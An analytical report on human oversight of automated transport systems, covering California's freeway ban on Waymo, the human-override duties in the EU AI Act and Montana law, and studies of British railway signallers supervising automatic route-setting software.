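The DMV issued its order after three Waymos entered an active closure on U.S. 101 near Burlingame on 5 November, and after the traffic break the next day. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) quotes the department's finding of an "imminent hazard to public safety". The order bars Waymo from running or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. To have it lifted, the company must show that its cars can detect and respond to work zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations, according to CBS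 News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

California's order does not apply in Phoenix, Miami or Austin, where Waymo stopped freeway rides voluntarily. It continued to test on freeways with trained staff at the wheel. On 19 November it filed one recall over closed freeway lanes and another over hand signals, each covering 4,488 vehicles. The next day, it was still working on the remedy for closed lanes. Freeway rides were still suspended on 30 November, according to Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026).

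In WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), Koopman welcomed the order as firmer than regulators' earlier actions. He expects it to hurt Waymo most on trips to airports. The restriction suits the problem better than a full suspension because it removes the cars from the roads where remote help is slowest and a mistake is most dangerous, while passengers can still use them on city streets.

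### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's latest claims are that, compared with human drivers, its cars have 95 percent fewer serious crashes and 82 percent fewer crashes that cause injury (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). These figures come from the company itself, but the differences are so large that only a serious flaw in the comparison would reverse them. If the figures are roughly right, taking every robotaxi off the road because some have blocked ambulances might cause more injuries than it prevented.

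The crash figures are less informative about the incidents in this section, because they would leave out a robotaxi that delays an ambulance for 40 minutes, which can contribute to a death without a collision. Waymo had also offered public freeway rides for only about a year, with a pause in the middle, so most of its mileage presumably comes from slower roads.

Waymo stresses that none of the 11 closed-lane incidents in the autumn led to a collision or injury, but 11 incidents are too few to be reassuring. If each carried the same independent risk of a collision, 11 without one would be consistent with a risk as high as 24 percent. The people at risk would include road workers on foot.

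Human drivers also pass school buses illegally, ignore cones and get in the way of ambulances. Before Waymo's safety board decided on the school bus recall, it looked at how often people pass buses illegally. A fair judgement of robotaxis would need the same comparison with human drivers for blocked emergency vehicles and closed lanes, and Waymo's headline crash figures don't include one.

Even if robotaxis and human drivers made mistakes at the same rate, robotaxis would be more likely to make them at the same time. A person who misunderstands a row of cones usually makes the mistake alone, but Waymo's cars share their software. Seven of them therefore entered closed lanes in the Bay Area on a single day, and hundreds may have stalled together in the blackout. Emergency vehicles can drive around one badly placed car but may have no way around a street full of them.

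SB 1246 will provide some of the missing evidence. It requires companies to record obstructions, technicians' response times and requests from emergency officials, and it requires the DMV to publish a quarterly summary for each company. Cities will then be able to compare robotaxi companies, but to compare robotaxis with human drivers they will still need a count of how often human drivers block ambulances.

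## Legal duties of human override and evidence from railway signalling

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers many more kinds of machine than California's robotaxi laws, and requires companies to build every "high-risk" AI system so that people can overrule it. Point 2 of Annex III, which lists high-risk uses, covers AI that serves as a safety component in managing road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

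Such rules assume that a person who supervises a machine can understand it, notice its mistakes and step in. Since the 1980s, British railway signallers have supervised software that sets routes for trains, and researchers have studied how well they do this.

### Which traffic systems are high-risk

A program that times traffic signals is hard to classify, because its purpose is to reduce delay but its failure can hurt people. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* changed the Act's definition of a safety component. The term now means a component whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. Software used only to optimise performance does not count unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

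For a signal optimiser, the answer therefore depends on what happens when it fails. A route planner that fails usually only wastes time. In *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, ERTICO, a European transport partnership, interprets the amendment as separating route optimisation from safety-critical controls.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) are not binding and came out two months before the amendment, but they include several examples from road traffic.

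| System | High-risk? | Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights | Yes | It directly affects road safety |
| A control system that communicates with road users and can give some of them priority | Yes | A fault could cause collisions or gridlock, or obstruct ambulances |
| Real-time translation between a control centre and drivers | Yes | Staff need it to communicate safely |
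| Analysis of traffic flow that does not itself change anything | No | It only provides information, and traffic systems can work without it |

In the last row, much depends on the person who receives the analysis. If an engineer copies every recommendation into the signal controller without checking it, the effect on the street is the same as if the software had changed the lights itself.

The European Commission also advises considering whether a backup could prevent the harm. A conflict monitor prevents conflicting green signals but does not help an ambulance stuck in a queue, so it would only partly support a supplier's argument that its controller is not a safety component.

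According to the draft, traffic AI is high-risk only if the road authority or operator using it is a "critical entity", which each member state designates under a separate directive. The same controller could therefore be high-risk in one city but not in another. The supplier may not know which applies, because the operator does not have to disclose its status.

A different item in Annex III covers AI that dispatches ambulances and other emergency services or sets priorities among calls. A modern AI system doing the job of London's 1992 ambulance dispatch software would therefore be high-risk whether or not it met the critical-entity test.

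### Rail, aviation and the new dates

The Act's duty of human oversight does not apply directly to AI in trains and aircraft. EU safety law already covers those products, so only a few of the Act's provisions apply to them directly. EU lawmakers are supposed to write matching requirements into rail and aviation law, which the European Union says will happen "in due course". The same arrangement covers road vehicles, including driverless ones.

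Separate treatment makes sense for aviation at least. The Act's general rule lets a person disregard an AI system in any situation, but a pilot who disregards a collision avoidance instruction may fly into the other aircraft.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including traffic management, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Its stated reasons are that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

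Older systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. Other older systems are exempt until their design changes significantly, and the exemption covers new units of a model that was already on sale. A private motorway operator could therefore buy a 2027 model in 2032 without having to meet the oversight rules.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the Act requires the provider, usually the company that builds the system, to enable the people who oversee the system to do five things. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the legal wording for the last four, and *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) summarises the first. The examples on the right are illustrative.

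| The person must be able to | In a traffic control room |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limitations | Know that the controller has no data on closed lanes |
| Remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it | Keep checking proposals after months of good ones |
| Interpret its output correctly | Recognise that a "long queue" may be a blocked road |
| Disregard, override or reverse an output | Hold a green that the controller wants to end |
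| Interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state | Switch the junction to a fixed plan or flashing red |

The last duty suits a traffic signal, which can halt in a safe state, but ambulance dispatch has no such state because emergency calls keep arriving after the computer stops. When London's system failed in 1992, patients needed a working manual process, which a stop button would not have provided. Article 15 of the Act mentions backup plans as one way to make a system robust but does not require them.

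Article 14 of the AI Act puts the main burden on the provider. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The provider must enable these people to be aware of over-reliance, but Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of it. They also doubt that a duty of awareness would be easy to enforce.

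The London control room of 1992 supports their point about context. Even with a perfect manual and an override button, its allocators would have lacked the information to decide when to use the override.

The 2026 amendment also weakened a more general duty on training. The Act originally required organisations to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. Organisations now have to take measures to "support" that understanding, and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The stricter duty in Article 26 remains for high-risk systems, but the standards for testing whether human oversight works were still in development in 2025. Until those standards exist, it is unclear how much regulators will expect beyond a stop button and a training course.

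### Montana and the security agencies

Montana's requirement is much lighter and is part of a law mainly meant to limit government restrictions on computing. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires an organisation that lets "critical" AI control a critical infrastructure facility to develop a reasonable risk management policy that considers a recognised framework. The organisation must do this "after deploying the system", but the Act sets no deadline. A plan prepared under federal requirements is enough to comply.

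The Montana Legislature's *SB 212* (2025) was stricter as introduced. It would have required a fallback mechanism that let the organisation continue operations and keep control of the facility without the AI. The organisation would also have had to test and review its policy every year. According to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*, legislators removed a duty to be able to disable the AI and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time".

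The deleted text went further in one respect than Article 14, which requires a safe halt but not continued service. An annual test might have revealed the kind of fault that emerged in London in November 1992, when the backup server did not cover the way staff were working.

The final Act may also exclude many of the systems that run transport. It defines AI as "machine learning-based", so it does not cover a conventional optimiser such as TRANSYT. It applies only to AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", a term it does not define. EU law can cover more systems, because the 2026 amendment's list of AI technologies includes systems based on search and optimisation.

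In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies from several countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which is useful guidance but not law. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment, such as pumps, power stations and railway signals. The guidance advises operators to understand the risks of AI, check that it suits the task, set up governance and testing, and build in human oversight and ways to fail safely. It warns against leaving safety decisions to large language models.

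The guidance also warns that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails. Article 14 covers only part of that problem, because a person can be aware of the risk of over-reliance and still be out of practice.

### How Automatic Route Setting works

Before a train can pass through a junction, a person or software has to set its route by moving the points and clearing the signals. In many British control centres, software called Automatic Route Setting (ARS) sets most routes. It follows the timetable and sets each route shortly before the train needs it. If two trains need the same piece of track at the same time, ARS predicts the delay that each order would cause and chooses the better order.

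Suppose a late express and a stopping train approach a junction together. Sending the stopping train first would delay the express by six minutes, while sending the express first would delay the stopping train by two. Software that minimises total delay therefore sends the express first. But the signaller knows that a two-minute delay may make passengers on the stopping train miss the last connection of the evening, which the software's calculation does not include.

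The signaller can inhibit ARS for one train and set its route by hand while the software continues to handle the rest. She can also inhibit it for a whole area. This makes sense when the timetable no longer describes what should happen, but it gives her far more work. If 20 trains an hour each need three routes, she has to set a route every minute.

An inhibited train waits at a red signal until someone sets its route, so the signaller has to remember which trains she has taken over. When she hands control back, the software may return to a plan she has abandoned, unless the timetable data has also changed.

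Separate safety equipment, called interlocking, rejects any route that conflicts with another, whether a person or Automatic Route Setting (ARS) requests it. A bad decision about the order of trains therefore usually causes minutes of delay rather than loss of life. Interlocking cannot detect a trespasser on the line, though, so signallers still need to be able to stop trains quickly.

### What the studies of signallers found

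Nora Balfe, Sarah Sharples and John Wilson studied ARS through interviews, an experiment and workplace observation. For *Development of Design Principles for Automated Systems in Transport Control* (2012), they and a colleague interviewed ten signallers who used it. The signallers generally understood ARS poorly and found it hard to predict, but they had developed largely successful ways of working around it.

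This finding raises a problem for Article 14, which treats understanding as the first condition of oversight. By their own account, the signallers supervised ARS effectively without meeting that condition. They may have needed only narrower knowledge, such as where ARS tends to produce bad decisions. The evidence comes from ten interviews, which cannot show how often the workarounds failed.

The experiment, reported in *Impact of Automation* (2015), compared three ways of signalling in a simulator.

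| Level of automation | Who sets the routes |
|---|---|
| Low | The signaller sets every route |
| Medium | The system sends trains along predefined paths |
| High | The software uses the timetable to set routes |

Balfe and colleagues measured performance, signallers' activity and their perceived workload during normal running and disruption. Perceived workload fell as automation increased in both conditions. Performance varied least between signallers at the highest level of automation. The medium level also brought much of the benefit, possibly with less cost and complexity.

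The more surprising result is that automation eased the signaller's load during disruption, perhaps because the software continued to route the unaffected trains while the signaller dealt with the problem. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating the easy parts of a job leaves people with the hard parts and less practice at them. On that argument, automation might have been expected to add to the load.

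The more consistent performance is weaker evidence of the signallers' ability, because if software makes most of the decisions, a strong signaller and a weak one will produce similar results until the software makes a serious mistake. A simulator session also cannot measure how ten years of watching ARS work affects signallers' skills.

For *Understanding Is Key* (2018), Balfe and colleagues observed experienced signallers at four control centres for 90 minutes each. They sorted each signaller's activity into five categories and compared it with answers to a trust questionnaire. Signallers behaved very differently from one another even when conditions at their workstations were similar. Those who intervened more often also differed on some aspects of trust from those who intervened less often.

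Earlier laboratory studies usually found that people's trust depends most on the automation's reliability and competence. In the control centres, understanding the automation was the strongest factor in signallers' trust. This does not prove that explaining ARS better would improve supervision, since signallers who take more interest in the system may understand it better and also use it differently. High trust also does not show that a signaller steps in at the right moments.

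The wide differences in signallers' behaviour matter for the law, however. A railway could give every signaller the same screen, training and power to inhibit ARS, and still get close supervision from one and very little from another. An inspector who checked only the equipment would not detect this difference.

### Why over-reliance is hard to correct

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, reviews the research on over-reliance on automation. People monitor a machine less well when other tasks compete for their attention. They miss problems that it fails to report, and they follow its advice when it is wrong. Both experts and beginners do this. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that simple practice does not cure complacency and that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias.

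If they are right, telling people about the bias will achieve little by itself. Changing the job may help more, for example by giving the supervisor fewer competing tasks or an independent source of information.

People can also intervene too often. Let p be the share of the software's decisions that are wrong, h the share of those that a person corrects, and f the share of good decisions that she replaces with bad ones. Then

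share of wrong decisions after supervision = p(1 − h) + (1 − p)f

Suppose the software makes 10 wrong decisions in every 1,000 and the supervisor corrects 6 of them. If she also wrongly overrides 2 in every 1,000 correct decisions, about 6 errors remain. If she wrongly overrides 10 in every 1,000, about 14 remain, which is worse than leaving the software alone. As the software becomes more reliable, the supervisor has to be more selective about overriding it. This count treats all errors as equally serious, but preventing one disaster can justify many needless delays.

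### Green's objection

Ben Green argues that even well-meant oversight rules can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He found that the policies assume people can do this, while the evidence suggests they cannot. The policies therefore make faulty or controversial systems look acceptable without fixing them. They also help agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility, because an official was supposedly in charge.

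Operators can easily be blamed for a system's failures, as London's ambulance crews were, and Article 14 could also shift blame onto them. If a traffic control system blocks an ambulance for ten minutes, its supplier can point out that the operator had an override and did not use it, even though she may have had 200 other junctions to watch.

Poor oversight often results from poor working conditions, which an organisation can change. Railway signallers have conditions that support good oversight. They supervise trains full-time, know how to do the work by hand, and have clear authority to take over a single train without shutting down the whole system. They also see the result of many decisions within minutes, so they can learn where ARS goes wrong, whereas an official who reviews an algorithm's benefit decisions may never find out which ones were mistaken.

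A city could copy much of this. Its traffic software could display the next planned change and the reason for it, and operators could regularly run junctions by hand to stay in practice. The city could limit how many junctions each person supervises, and assure operators in writing that nobody will punish them for a reasonable override that turns out to be unnecessary.

The reply works better for railways than for the AI systems that Article 14 mainly covers. ARS follows a timetable that the signaller can read, and interlocking catches the most dangerous errors. A learned signal controller has no timetable to compare its choices with, and any written explanation it gives may be unreliable. Even with the timetable and interlocking, signallers found ARS hard to predict.

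Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, to produce evidence that its planned form of oversight works, and to submit both to public review before it adopts the system. He does not propose removing people from the process. His proposal fits well with the reply, because an agency can test whether better explanations, practice and staffing improve oversight.

The test for a traffic control room could resemble the signalling experiment. Operators would supervise the software in a simulator through quiet and busy shifts, and testers would insert wrong decisions without warning. The city could then estimate its own values for h and f from the results. If operators caught most errors on quiet shifts but few on busy ones, the city would need more staff or a separate safety device before it could count their supervision as a safeguard.
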